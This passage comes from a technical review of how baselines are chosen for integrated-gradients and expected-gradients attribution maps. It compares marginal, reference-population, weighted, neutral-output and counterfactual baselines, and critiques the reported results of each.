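Chen and colleagues found the same effect in health data. They trained a linear model on data from 25,535 people to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. The marginal values assigned no importance to body mass index, while the conditional values assigned it some because it is correlated with the features the model uses. They point out that this could help detect bias, since a model may rely on a sensitive feature through other features correlated with it.

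Chen and colleagues conclude that the right choice depends on the application, and give one example on each side. In the first, a bank's model predicts loan defaults. They ranked each applicant's features by their attributions and set up to ten of them to the average value, in that order. The predicted risk fell much further with the marginal ranking. But in a linear model, the marginal attribution $\beta_i(x_i - \mu_i)$ is exactly how much the output falls when a feature is set to its mean, so the marginal ranking was almost certain to do better. The test confirms that marginal attributions describe the model's behaviour, but it gives little evidence about which advice would help an applicant in real life.

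The other example, from biology, used the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of them. The model was sparse and linear, a kind that tends to use one gene from a correlated group and leave out the rest. Conditional values recovered more of the 40 genes because they also gave credit to genes the model had left out. Marginal values did about as well when applied to a different model, which spreads weight across correlated genes. Training that model took seconds, compared with six hours to prepare the conditional calculation.

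Someone who wants to know which pixels a classifier uses is in the same position as the loan applicant, and Chen and colleagues recommend the marginal approach for most such explanations. EG's independence from the input is then partly a strength, because a pixel the network never uses gets exactly zero. A doctor who wants to know which parts of the retina carry information about a disease might instead prefer to share credit among correlated pixels.

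The case for marginal filling is weaker for deep networks than these examples suggest. They all use linear or logistic models, whose coefficients are the same for every input, so an impossible combination of features does no harm. A deep network's slopes can be quite different for a whale in a kitchen than for a whale at sea. *shapr* also warns that marginal values can be misleading when features depend strongly on each other, as neighbouring pixels do.

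However, conditional filling is hard with photographs. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) describes it as averaging only over samples that share the input's known values. Hardly any two photographs agree exactly on even a few hundred pixels, so a second model would have to generate plausible fillings, and its errors would affect the map.

### How the reference population changes the map

The two-pixel model, $f(x_1, x_2) = x_2 - x_1$ at the input $(0, 1)$, shows how the population affects the attributions. Because the model is linear, EG depends only on the mean reference image $(\mu_1, \mu_2)$, and it attributes $\mu_1$ to the object and $1 - \mu_2$ to the background. Suppose a dataset has two classes of equal size: dark objects on bright backgrounds, $(0, 1)$, and bright objects on dark backgrounds, $(1, 0)$.

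| References | Object pixel | Background pixel | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| All training images | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Other class only | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Same class only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Same class, with objects of varying brightness (mean 0.3) | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |

When the references come from the other class, the map shows what distinguishes the input from that class. The map is blank when the references are identical to the input, because there is no difference to attribute.

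The last row is closer to a real class because its objects vary in brightness. Their background is always white, so it gets zero attribution even though the model depends on it as much as on the object. References from the same class can only show why this image scores higher or lower than other members of its class. Features that all the members share get zero attribution, even though the network may use them to recognise the class.

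The choice matters more when the input's class makes up a larger share of the dataset. If a fraction $p$ of the references match the input and the rest are inverted, each pixel gets $1 - p$. In ImageNet, only about one training image in 1,000 belongs to the input's class, so drawing from all images is almost the same as drawing from the other classes. In a medical dataset where 90% of the images are healthy, drawing from all images would give each pixel 0.1 for a healthy input and 0.9 for a diseased one. The attributions would then depend on the class proportions, which reflect how somebody collected the data.

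Vu, Vo and colleagues object to sampling the whole dataset for this reason in *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (2025). They explain classifiers of microscope slides, where the input is a collection of feature vectors for small patches of tissue. They argue that the comparison loses its power to discriminate when the input and the reference share a class, so for a slide with a tumour they draw reference patches from slides without one. Their evaluation also starts from opposite-class patches and replaces them with patches from the slide being explained, so it represents absence in the same way as the method it tests.

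Zhuo and Ge likewise compare defective silicon wafers only with normal ones. Most tasks have no single obvious class for comparison, so for those they draw from many other classes. A user can also choose the comparison class. *GANMEX* (2020) uses a baseline from that class to explain why an image belongs to its own class rather than the chosen one.

Choosing similar or dissimilar classes also changes the map. Zhuo and Ge compared references from similar classes, meaning those among the network's top three predictions, with references from other classes, and found that similar classes gave cleaner but less complete maps. They also scored how well the maps separated human-annotated object pixels from the rest (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect). For photographs with a second, distracting object, similar classes scored 0.905 and dissimilar ones 0.864. For objects on plain backgrounds, similar classes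 scored 0.755 and dissimilar ones 0.781.

They measured this for their own method, which uses the references to build a new baseline, so the size of the effect may differ for EG. The direction makes sense for EG too, because a Doberman's four legs are unusual compared with teapots but not with other large dogs.

### Does EG give the background too much credit?

EG with training images has a reputation for highlighting backgrounds. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2023) say in *Local Path Integration for Attribution* that it often overestimates the importance of irrelevant background, and they show maps in which it appears to do so.

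The formula suggests a reason. Nearly every background pixel in a photograph differs from the matching pixel in a random training image, so its distance is non-zero and its attribution is small only if the gradients are small or cancel across references. A black baseline hides this problem for dark backgrounds by automatically giving them zero attribution.

Yang and colleagues ran insertion and deletion tests on 50,000 ImageNet photographs, adding or removing pixels in order of attribution and recording the network's output. A good map should score high on insertion and low on deletion. They didn't measure how much attribution falls on backgrounds.

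| Method | VGG-16, insertion | VGG-16, deletion | ResNet-34, insertion | ResNet-34, deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.227 | 0.227 | 0.355 | 0.356 |
| Plain gradient | 0.418 | 0.204 | 0.487 | 0.175 |
| IG, black baseline | 0.425 | 0.222 | 0.489 | 0.425 |
| EG | 0.443 | 0.180 | 0.526 | 0.259 |
| Local path integration | 0.487 | 0.175 | 0.547 | 0.257 |

Expected gradients (EG) beat integrated gradients in all four columns. Yang and colleagues' own method beat EG, but on deletion the margins were tiny, and for ResNet-34 the plain gradient did better than either.

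In Zhuo and Ge's tests on ImageNet, their version of EG separated object from background better than IG with a black baseline, scoring 0.666 against 0.536. On photographs of faces, the two scored about the same, 0.698 for EG and 0.705 for IG. EG may credit backgrounds more than it should, but these scores don't show it doing so more than IG with the usual black baseline.

Some of the background attribution could also be sampling error. Yang and colleagues used only 20 references per photograph, with one gradient each, and found that EG's scores improved with more samples. Some of the background attribution may be correct, since a network can learn that killer whales appear at sea.

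They address this by grouping the training images by the network's logits, into nine clusters for VGG-16 and seven for ResNet-34, and drawing references only from the input's own cluster. With 1,000 classes and seven clusters, a cluster would cover about 140 classes on average, so the references come from broadly similar classes.

Yang and colleagues base this on the small regions within which a ReLU network is linear. They want the attributions to depend on the input only through the slopes in its region, and they argue that a reference from the same region achieves this because the difference $x - x'$ can then be left out. But that difference matters even within one region. The two-pixel model is linear everywhere, so every baseline lies in the input's region, yet black and white baselines give opposite maps. Clusters of 140 classes are also far larger than a network's linear regions, so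 the better scores probably have another cause, such as more closely matched references.

### Weighting the baselines

EG gives every reference the same weight. Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Visual Feature Attribution via Weighted Integrated Gradients*, argue that some baselines produce better maps than others for a given photograph and should count for more. Their method, weighted integrated gradients (WG), computes a separate IG map for each of $n$ baselines and combines them:

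$$WG_i(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{n} w_k\, IG_i(x, x^{(k)}), \qquad w_k = \frac{1/D_k}{\sum_j 1/D_j}$$

The fitness score $D_k$ is the number of pixels a program has to mask to halve the network's score, starting with the highest-ranked pixels in baseline $k$'s map. A lower $D_k$ is better. If $D_k$ is 1,000 for one map and 4,000 for another, their weights are 0.8 and 0.2. The program finds $D_k$ by binary search, which assumes that the network's score keeps falling as more pixels are masked.

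Tran and colleagues formally define $D$ as the size of the smallest set of pixels that has this effect. By this definition, $D$ would be the same for every baseline, because it doesn't depend on a map. The measured value varies between baselines only because the search masks pixels in the order each map gives.

The attributions sum to $f(x)$ minus the weighted mean of the outputs on the baselines, so WG keeps a form of completeness. The argument that WG also puts more credit on the right pixels depends on the assumption that, averaged over many photographs, baselines with better fitness place a larger share of their positive attribution on truly relevant pixels. It follows almost directly that giving these baselines larger weights raises the average share.

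Nobody knows which pixels are relevant, so Tran and colleagues checked the assumption with object outlines from COCO, a dataset of photographs with labelled regions. The expected trend appeared on all seven networks, with small reversals for VGG16 and VGG19. Baselines with good fitness therefore tend to highlight the labelled object, but this test can't establish whether the network relied on the object or on its surroundings.

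The main results compare WG against equal weights. The deletion score is the network's average confidence as a program removes the highest-ranked pixels, so lower is better. The overlap score measures agreement with the object's outline, so higher is better.

| Network | Deletion, equal weights | Deletion, WG | Overlap, equal weights | Overlap, WG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | 0.084 | 0.064 | 0.418 | 0.462 |
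| MobileNetV2 | 0.021 | 0.014 | 0.414 | 0.459 |
| ResNet50 | 0.044 | 0.029 | 0.390 | 0.448 |
| ResNet101 | 0.057 | 0.037 | 0.391 | 0.463 |
| VGG16 | 0.035 | 0.027 | 0.423 | 0.488 |
| VGG19 | 0.029 | 0.022 | 0.427 | 0.459 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.132 | 0.106 | 0.387 | 0.409 |

WG did better on every network. Deletion scores improved by 19% to 36% and overlap by 6% to 19%. Changing the masking target from 50% of the original score to 30% or 70% made little difference.

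The deletion result is much less impressive than it looks, because the fitness score is itself a deletion measure. WG gives most weight to the maps whose top pixels lower the model's score fastest when masked, and the deletion test then measures the same thing. Overlap is a more independent check, and the gains on it are smaller.

The comparison also provides little evidence about EG with training images, because it used none as baselines. Tran and colleagues use "EG" for the equal-weight average over six baselines: a black image, a white image, the photograph's median colour, the mean colour of its four corners and two draws of uniform noise. The corner colour is often close to the background colour, and such a baseline reduces the attribution given to a plain background whether or not the network uses it. If WG gives that baseline more weight, this could explain some of the gain in overlap.

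WG could in principle weight training images too, but it would be slow. With six baselines it took 3.45 seconds per photograph, compared with 0.60 for equal weights. At that rate, 200 training images would take nearly two minutes. EG can use just one gradient per reference, but WG has to compute a complete map for each reference before scoring it. The weights would also differ from one photograph to the next, so two maps made from the same 200 references would no longer compare their inputs with the same average image.

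## Baselines defined by a neutral model output

Baselines built from colours, blurs, noise or training images define a missing pixel by what people see in a picture or by what a dataset contains. Several researchers have instead tried to derive a neutral baseline from the model, meaning an image for which its output shows no preference, but they disagree about what counts as no preference. Sundararajan and colleagues set an early and very loose requirement of this kind in 2017, when they asked for a baseline with a near-zero score.

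The advantage of defining a baseline by a neutral output instead of a colour is that the definition doesn't depend on how the pixels are encoded. If someone adds a checkerboard to every image and adjusts the network to compensate, as Kindermans and colleagues did, the new neutral images are the old ones plus the checkerboard. However, a network usually gives a neutral output for a vast number of images, and integrated gradients (IG) can produce a different map with each one as the baseline.

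### The threshold of a decision

Izzo, Lipani and colleagues (2020), in *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs*, call an output value $\alpha$ neutral if the user's decision depends on whether the prediction is above or below it. For a bank that refuses credit when the predicted risk of default exceeds 20%, $\alpha$ is 0.2. Their baseline is an input for which the model outputs exactly $\alpha$, so the attributions sum to $f(x) - \alpha$, which for the bank is the applicant's predicted risk minus the threshold. Averaging over the training data doesn't let the user set this reference value. The paper is about Shapley values, but the same baseline can be used for IG.

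Many inputs produce the output $\alpha$, so the paper adds a rule for choosing one in a single-layer model whose output always rises or always falls as a given feature increases. The user picks a number $p$ between 0 and 1. Every feature that raises the output takes the value at quantile $p$ of its own distribution in the data, and every feature that lowers it takes the value at quantile $1 - p$. As $p$ goes from 0 to 1, every feature moves from its least favourable value in the data to its most favourable. The output changes continuously along the way, so some $p$ gives $\alpha$, and a program finds it by raising $p$ in small steps.

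Izzo and colleagues call these candidates "fair" because they treat every feature alike relative to its distribution. Take the two-pixel model $f(x_1, x_2) = x_2 - x_1$ at the input $(0, 1)$, with the threshold $\alpha = 0$. If the brightness of both pixels is spread evenly from 0 to 1 in the data, the fair candidates are $(1 - p,\ p)$. The neutral one is mid-grey, which gives each pixel an attribution of 0.5. But if the object pixel $x_1$ varies only from 0 to 0.6, the candidates are $(0.6(1 - p),\ p)$ and the output is zero at $p = 0.375$. The object then gets 0.375 and the background 0.625, although the model, input and threshold are the same.

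The rule becomes unwieldy for deeper networks, where a feature can raise the output in one context and lower it in another. Izzo and colleagues treat each neuron as a single-layer model and work backwards from the output, which produces a separate baseline for every route through the later layers. A network with three hidden layers of 100 neurons each would need a million baselines. They acknowledge that the computation grows exponentially with the number of hidden layers, which rules the method out for ordinary image classifiers.

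Tests of the neutral baseline used 100 synthetic datasets with five independent features each, and a few hundred records of credit card clients with 23 features, with a threshold of 0.5. As features were removed, only the neutral baseline brought the absolute log-odds of the prediction steadily down to zero on all the data. The final value of zero follows from the definition, since an input made entirely of neutral values scores 0.5.

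In a second test, Izzo and colleagues replaced the top-ranked features with their averages, retrained the model and measured how much worse it performed. Averaging over the training data did best on the synthetic datasets, and the neutral baseline did best on the credit data. They conclude that the two approaches rank features equally well. The reason to use their baseline is therefore what the attributions add up to, not better rankings.

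The weakest premise is that a prediction at the threshold means the image lacks information. A classifier that separates cats from dogs might give 0.5 to a plain grey image, but also to a photograph of a cat beside a dog, because the evidence for each class balances. Using that photograph as the baseline would leave traces of both animals in the attribution map.

### The nearest point on the boundary

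*Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*, by Morasso, Dolci and colleagues, also puts the baseline on the decision boundary, where two classes each have a probability of 0.5. They add that the baseline must lie within the data distribution, because training doesn't constrain the network elsewhere, and must be the boundary point closest to the input. The line from a more distant boundary point to the input may cross the boundary again, and they argue that the extra crossings corrupt the attributions.

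Informed Baseline Search starts from a sample. If the network predicts class 1, the algorithm moves the point part of the way towards a random training sample from class 0, and vice versa. The step is proportional to the prediction's distance from 0.5. For example, a point with a prediction of 0.9 moves 40% of the way. The algorithm repeats this until the prediction is close enough to 0.5. The user runs it many times to get many boundary points, then picks the one nearest to the input.

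The proof that the search ends is incomplete. It shows that the step is zero only on the boundary, so the search can't stop anywhere else, but it doesn't show that the search ever reaches the boundary. An optional setting that shrinks the steps over time, meant to prevent endless loops, could also make the search stall before it gets there.

Morasso and colleagues present positive attributions as a benefit of the nearest point. The reason is geometric. The shortest line from the input meets the boundary at a right angle, and so does the gradient of $f$, so at the baseline each distance $x_i - x'_i$ has the same sign as the slope for that pixel. In a linear model with weights $w_i$, the slope is the same along the whole line, and the attributions are

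$$IG_i(x) = \left(f(x) - \alpha\right) \frac{w_i^2}{\sum_j w_j^2}$$

For an input on the favoured side of the boundary, no attribution can be negative, even for a pixel whose value would ordinarily count against the class. A pixel with twice the weight of another gets four times the attribution. The relative attributions are also the same for every input, so in this case the map reflects only the model's weights, not what is unusual about a particular image. In a deep network, the gradients can change along the line from the baseline to the input, so some attributions can be negative.

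This is a problem for how Morasso and colleagues want to use the sign. In their example, a model distinguishes Alzheimer's patients from healthy people, and a doctor wants to know whether a larger hippocampus counts for or against the disease. If all attributions are positive, the doctor can't tell from their signs. Morasso and colleagues therefore recommend examining the distance and the average gradient separately, which gives up the single number per feature that IG was supposed to provide.

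All of their evidence comes from synthetic data: two datasets with two features, one with three, and 2,500 simulated brain images in which 53 of 5,290 features carried information about the class. The boundary points they found agreed with two existing tools for mapping decision boundaries, which confirms that the search finds the boundary but not that the nearest point gives the most accurate attributions. To support the latter claim, they rely on examples in which the nearest point gave positive attributions and a distant or random baseline gave mixed signs, but mixed signs are a fault only if one assumes that attributions should be positive.

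Both extra conditions would be harder to satisfy with photographs. Every point the search visits is a weighted average of training samples, which for photographs would look like several images superimposed. For an ordinary image classifier, the true nearest boundary point is typically an adversarial example, which the 2017 paper warned against using as a baseline.

### Equal probabilities for every class

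With more than two classes, a tie between two of them still leaves the model with a strong preference for that pair over the rest. Tan (2022), in *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients*, instead asks for the image on which the network is least certain about all the classes. He measures uncertainty by the entropy of the predicted probabilities,

$$H = -\sum_{c=1}^{C} y_c \log y_c$$

which is largest when every class has the probability $1/C$. Tan argues that a black image is uninformative for people and a mean image for a dataset, but neither needs to be uninformative for the model. A classifier trained to tell black images from white ones would be very confident about a black image.

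The search uses gradient ascent, which changes the pixels in small steps, each in the direction that raises the entropy. The result doesn't depend on the photograph being explained, so one search per network is enough. Tan also tests a simpler version that gives all pixels the same value and tries every value in the valid range.

Tan first used small artificial tabular datasets in which he knew which features determined the label. He computed IG with every uniform baseline value and compared the attributions with the known answer. The error was lowest close to the value with the highest entropy. The correct attributions for MNIST handwritten digits are unknown, so he used a weighted vote of 17 explanation methods instead. The best baseline values almost coincided with the entropy peak for two networks, but only shifted towards it for two others. Agreement with a vote is weaker evidence than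 agreement with a known answer, because the methods may share the same faults.

Tan then compared baselines with an ablation test, which overwrites highly ranked pixels and measures how uncertain the network becomes. Higher scores are better.

| Baseline | MNIST, fully connected | MNIST, convolutional | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking, no IG | 0.010 | 0.160 | 0.322 |
| Zero | 0.272 | 0.531 | 0.383 |
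| Blurred input | 0.274 | 0.517 | 0.379 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.274 | 0.493 | 0.451 |
| Maximum entropy, one value for all pixels | 0.277 | 0.542 | 0.390 |
| Maximum entropy, free pixels | 0.321 | 0.511 | 0.445 |

The free version clearly leads only on the fully connected network. On the convolutional network it does worse than zeros, and on ResNet-18, the only network trained on photographs, Gaussian noise scores slightly higher. The results are mixed even though the test favours the new baseline by overwriting pixels with the maximum-entropy image and scoring the rise in entropy.

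A uniform prediction does not necessarily mean that the image lacks information. If 90% of the patients in a dataset are healthy, a well-calibrated classifier with no evidence should give a probability of 90% for healthy. An image that gets 50% must contain enough evidence to multiply the odds of disease by nine. Uniformity also depends on the choice of labels. ImageNet has more than 100 dog breeds, so a uniform prediction gives "some kind of dog" a probability of over 10%, while an object with a single label gets 0.1%.

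The search can also return different baselines, and therefore different attribution maps, depending on the starting image. Suppose the two-pixel model's output is the logit of one class and the other class has a logit of 0. Both classes then have a probability of 0.5 whenever the pixels are equal. Gradient ascent from a black image stays at black because the entropy is already at its maximum, and the object pixel gets zero attribution. From white, it stays at white, and the background pixel gets zero attribution. From $(0.1, 0.3)$, it ends at $(0.2, 0.2)$.

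Tan argues that the baseline accounts for correlations between pixels because the network learned from real images. But a classifier learns to separate classes, not to recognise realistic images, and an image can produce a high-entropy output without being realistic.

### A path towards a uniform prediction

*FRInGe*, by Martino and Tschiatschek, adopts Tan's uniform prediction but doesn't fix a baseline image in advance. The method, Fisher–Rao Integrated Gradients, starts from the photograph and gradually changes it until the prediction is as close to uniform as the procedure can get. It works as follows:

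1. The program computes the class probabilities for the photograph and sets the uniform prediction as the target.
2. It takes the square root of every probability, which turns each prediction into a point on a sphere. It then marks evenly spaced waypoints along the shortest arc from the photograph's prediction to the uniform one.
3. It changes the image so that the prediction moves towards the next waypoint. The direction takes into account how strongly the prediction responds to different changes, and two smoothness terms discourage speckled changes and fine detail.
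4. It limits each step in two ways, by the estimated change in the prediction and by the total change in the pixel values.
5. At every step it multiplies the gradient of the class logit by the change in each pixel, and adds up the results. Finally it reverses their signs, because the path ran away from the photograph.

With two classes at 0.9 and 0.1, for example, the waypoint halfway to a uniform prediction is about 0.72 and 0.28. Martino and Tschiatschek point out that this way of measuring distance between predictions is the only one, up to scale, that meets a standard statistical invariance requirement. This determines the route between predictions, but many images share each prediction, so steps 3 and 4 need additional rules to determine the route between images.

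The image at the end of the path, $x_T$, plays the role of the baseline. Completeness holds only for that image:

$$\sum_i A_i \approx F(x) - F(x_T)$$

Here $A_i$ is the attribution and $F$ is the class logit. If the search stops before it finds a neutral baseline, the attributions still add up to the difference in $F$ between the image and the baseline, but the model's prediction at that baseline is not neutral.

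The final prediction can be far from uniform. Without the limit on pixel changes, its average divergence from the uniform prediction was 0.15 for ResNet-18 but 2.44 for ResNet-50, roughly equivalent to a prediction spread evenly over 88 classes instead of 1,000. The limit, which the main experiments used, tends to increase this divergence. With the limit, numerical error caused the attributions to miss the actual change in the logit by an average of 1% for ResNet-18 and 42% for ResNet-50. Each photograph also has its own endpoint, so maps of different photographs don't share a reference image.

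Martino and Tschiatschek compared FRInGe with ten other methods on six ImageNet networks, using 1,001 images. Their insertion test starts from a blurred image. A magnitude-aligned version also measures whether the sizes of the attributions match the recovery in the network's confidence. Higher scores are better on both tests.

| Network | Magnitude-aligned: IG | FRInGe | Blur IG | Insertion: IG | FRInGe | Blur IG |
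|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 0.673 | 0.761 | 0.735 | 0.647 | 0.709 | 0.758 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.443 | 0.597 | 0.577 | 0.415 | 0.492 | 0.563 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.516 | 0.648 | 0.619 | 0.481 | 0.581 | 0.621 |
| ResNet-101 | 0.577 | 0.679 | 0.662 | 0.570 | 0.641 | 0.694 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.588 | 0.691 | 0.666 | 0.587 | 0.681 | 0.704 |
| VGG-19 | 0.479 | 0.588 | 0.596 | 0.450 | 0.503 | 0.567 |

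FRInGe beat ordinary IG throughout and had the best magnitude-aligned insertion score of the eleven methods on every network except VGG-19. But Blur IG, which sharpens a blurred photograph step by step and doesn't look for a neutral output, did better than FRInGe on plain insertion and deletion for all six networks. Martino and Tschiatschek suggest that Blur IG may benefit because the tests also replace pixels with blurred ones. FRInGe's smoothness terms could give it a similar advantage.

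FRInGe's ablation study suggests that smoothness matters more than neutrality. Removing both smoothness terms while keeping the uniform target and the geometry lowered the insertion score to 0.347 for ResNet-18 and 0.557 for Inception-v3. This version scored lower on insertion than ordinary IG on all six networks. A preference for smooth images therefore accounts for FRInGe's lead over IG on this test, and a neutral output alone didn't produce better rankings.

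The method is also slow. On a fast graphics processor, one map took 44 to 319 seconds, 4.7 to 22 times as long as IG with 300 steps. FRInGe-B, a version that needs less computation, compares the explained class only with all the others combined and aims for a probability of $1/C$ for that class. It improved insertion and deletion on five of the six networks. With 1,000 classes, however, the target probability is 0.001, which an ordinary photograph of something else could meet. As *FRInGe* acknowledges, the rest of the probability may be concentrated on a few other classes, so in practice this definition of neutrality is almost as loose as the near-zero rule of 2017.

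### The case for ignoring the output

Cui and Fan reject the whole approach. They argue that the input alone should determine the baseline and that a user should accept whatever output the model gives for that baseline. Their example is again DETR, which predicts a class score and four coordinates for the box around each object.

A baseline can be defined as an image for which the model's output is neutral, but an image that is neutral for one output may not be neutral for another. DETR, for example, predicts both box coordinates and class scores. The natural zero is the image's origin for the coordinates and a probability of 0 for the class score. The user would have to find an image for which DETR predicts a box at the origin, and that image might still have a high class score. A black image doesn't solve this, since DETR still produces boxes and scores for it.

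They also argue that the near-zero rule only seemed to work because researchers mostly applied IG to classifiers, where the softmax pushes most scores close to zero. Box coordinates don't go through a softmax. This is a strong objection to neutrality as a general principle, because no position of a box edge is neutral in the way that equal class scores are. Izzo and colleagues left models that predict a quantity to future work.

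Their other argument, that it is almost impossible to work back from an output to an input, is less convincing. That may be true of exact inversion, but Tan's gradient ascent and FRInGe both find images with roughly the desired prediction. More often, the difficulty is that too many images produce that prediction.

Cui and Fan still prefer a baseline of zeros, but the available test results don't support it as the best choice for IG. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) reports results for IG with three baselines on 500 ImageNet images and ResNet-18. On a score that combines insertion and deletion, a zero image got 0.156, the mean colour 0.272 and a blurred copy 0.304. Cui and Fan would not accept this evidence, because they think removing pixels destroys the relationships between them and makes such tests unreliable.

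Cui and Fan prefer to judge a map by its attribution error, the gap between the sum of the attributions and the actual change in the output. *Unraveling the Real Working Mechanism and Inherent Flaws of GAE* (2026) describes the scheme as a more rigorous improvement to IG. But that gap is the completeness error, which shrinks to zero for every baseline as the number of steps grows, so it can't show that a baseline of zeros is better than any other. Cui and Fan allow the user to choose any image as the baseline, as long as the explanation refers to the difference from it, so they are arguing less for a black baseline than for stating the comparison.

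### What neutrality leaves open

The two-pixel model shows why a neutral output can't replace that choice. Every uniform baseline $(c, c)$ has an output of exactly 0, but the attribution is $c$ for the object and $1 - c$ for the background. Increasing $c$ from 0 to 1 therefore shifts the attribution from all background to all object. Checking the output more precisely wouldn't help choose between these baselines, because their outputs are identical.

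This isn't a quirk of having two pixels. In any linear model, $IG_i = w_i(x_i - x'_i)$, so the requirement $f(x') = \alpha$ is the same equation as

$$\sum_i IG_i = f(x) - \alpha$$

Requiring a neutral output fixes the sum of the attributions but not how that sum is divided among the pixels. Any set of attributions with that sum comes from some neutral baseline, provided that pixels with zero weight get zero attribution and the baseline's values stay within the valid range. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* makes the general point that completeness determines the sum, while how it is divided depends on the baseline and the path.

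A deep network's neutral images are more complicated, but there are usually many of them. A tie between two classes imposes one equation on the 150,528 pixel values. Even equal probabilities for 1,000 classes impose only 999 equations, which typically leaves about 149,500 directions in which the image can change without affecting the prediction. Each method therefore needs a second rule to choose among the neutral images, and in the two-pixel model these rules lead to different attribution maps.

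| Second rule | Neutral baseline | Object pixel | Background pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched quantiles, both pixels vary from 0 to 1 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Matched quantiles, object pixel varies from 0 to 0.6 | (0.375, 0.375) | 0.375 | 0.625 |
| Nearest point | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Nearest point, changes to the object pixel count double | (0.2, 0.2) | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Gradient ascent from black | (0, 0) | 0 | 1 |
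| Gradient ascent from white | (1, 1) | 1 | 0 |

Choosing the nearest point is easier to defend than choosing a colour, because someone might really want to know the smallest change that would undo the decision. But which change is smallest depends on how one measures change. In the fourth row, doubling the scale of one pixel moves most of the credit to the other. The three colour channels of ordinary photographs have similar scales, so this effect would be small for them, but measuring brightness on a nonlinear scale or using a different colour system would still change which image is nearest.

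Matched quantiles are better suited to loan applications than to images, because an applicant's income and debts have stable meanings, while a pixel at a fixed position may show sky in one photograph and a beak in the next. Gradient ascent doesn't provide a principle for choosing a baseline, since its result depends on the starting point. Starting from black for convenience may produce only a slightly altered black baseline.

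It is reasonable to expect photographs to be smooth, but this is a human assumption about what images look like, the kind neutral baselines were meant to avoid. Someone must also choose how strongly to enforce smoothness. Martino and Tschiatschek searched for settings that scored well on insertion, deletion and a third test, using some of the same images as in the final comparison. This is more systematic than picking a colour, but it makes the baseline depend on the tests.

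Requiring the baseline to be realistic would exclude adversarial copies and speckled images, and it is the only one of these rules that directly addresses the worry about off-distribution inputs. Averaging training samples, as in Informed Baseline Search, doesn't produce realistic photographs. A generative model could produce more realistic baselines, but the user would still have to decide which parts of the original photograph to keep.

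## Baselines that show the same image without the class

A counterfactual baseline is a realistic image that is close to the input but lacks the evidence for the class being explained. For an X-ray of a collapsed lung, the baseline would be an X-ray of the same patient with a healthy lung. Many images give a neutral output, and requiring the baseline to be close to the input narrows the choice. Ideally the two images differ only in the lung, so the attribution map marks only the lung.

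For most patients, no matching X-ray without the class exists, so a generative model (a network that produces realistic images) has to create one. The explanation then also depends on the generator, and most disagreements about counterfactual baselines are about how far to trust it.

### When the disease is a missing signal

In *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025) argue for counterfactual baselines in medicine, where the absence of something can be a sign of disease. Their main example is manometry, in which a catheter with pressure sensors records a swallow as an image, with brightness representing pressure in the oesophagus. A healthy swallow produces a wave of high pressure. In several disorders the wave is weak or absent, so the evidence for the disease is a dark region where the wave should be.

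A model with one input shows what each baseline does with such a gap. Let $p$ be the pressure at a point the wave should pass through, from 0 to 1, and let the disease score be $f(p) = 1 - p$. The patient has no wave, so $p = 0$. For a baseline pressure $p'$, integrated gradients (IG) gives

$$IG = (0 - p') \times (-1) = p'$$

The gap's credit equals the baseline's pressure at that point. In the table, a healthy wave has a pressure of 0.8 and passes this point in one of every four training recordings.

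| Baseline | Pressure at this point | Attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 0 | 0 |
| Blurred input, no pressure nearby | 0 | 0 |
| Uniform noise | random, 0 to 1 | random, 0 to 1 |
| Expected gradients over training recordings | 0.2 on average | 0.2 |
| Healthy version of the same swallow | 0.8 | 0.8 |

A baseline of zeros gives the gap no attribution because the gap is already zero, just as a black baseline gives none to a black beetle. A blurred baseline also fails, because there is no nearby pressure to spread into the gap. Expected gradients (EG) gives the gap some attribution, but averaging dilutes it because most references have no wave at that exact point. EG can also give attribution to the many places where the patient's recording differs from the references for reasons unrelated to the disease. A baseline of ones would give the gap full attribution, but no patient has maximum pressure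 everywhere.

### Semantic missingness and its two propositions

Geiger and colleagues call their alternative semantic missingness. A baseline meets this definition if the model's score on it is near neutral, it looks like a real image, and it stays close to the input. Morasso and colleagues set similar conditions for points on a decision boundary, but Geiger and colleagues define absence medically, so their baseline shows a normal patient.

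Geiger and colleagues support the idea with two propositions about an ideal counterfactual $x^*$. This image has a neutral score and differs from the input only in a minimal set $S$ of pixels that cause the prediction. The first proposition states that

$$IG_i = 0 \ \text{ for every } i \notin S, \qquad \sum_{i \in S} IG_i = f(x) - f(x^*)$$

The proof is that the factor $x_i - x^*_i$ is zero outside $S$, so by completeness the attributions inside $S$ sum to the whole difference in the model's output between the image and the baseline. But this is the same effect as baseline-colour blindness, in which pixels that match the baseline get no attribution. The argument holds for any baseline and any model, including an untrained one. If the baseline were the X-ray with one corner painted grey, the map could mark only that corner.

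By the proposition, the map can therefore highlight only what the generator changed. Suppose a hospital prints a marker on the X-rays of its sickest patients, and the classifier has learned to rely on it. If the generator makes the lung look healthy but leaves the marker in place, the marker gets zero attribution. The classifier would still score the baseline as diseased, so by completeness the attributions would sum to very little, which gives some warning. Running the classifier on the baseline before reading the map is worthwhile.

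The second proposition covers imperfect counterfactuals. For any baseline $b$,

$$\lVert IG(x; b) - IG(x; x^*) \rVert \le \left( \tfrac{L}{2} \lVert x - x^* \rVert + G \right) \lVert b - x^* \rVert$$

Here $L$ limits how fast the gradient can change between nearby images, and $G$ is the largest slope along the lines from the baselines to the input. The closer the baseline is to the ideal, the smaller the largest possible error. (A ReLU network has no finite $L$, because its gradient jumps between linear zones.)

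An upper bound does not guarantee that attributions steadily improve as the counterfactual approaches the ideal, although Geiger and colleagues later write that it does. For example, one baseline might be off by 0.5 at a pixel the model ignores, and another off by 0.1 at a pixel it uses. The first is farther from the ideal but gives a perfect attribution map.

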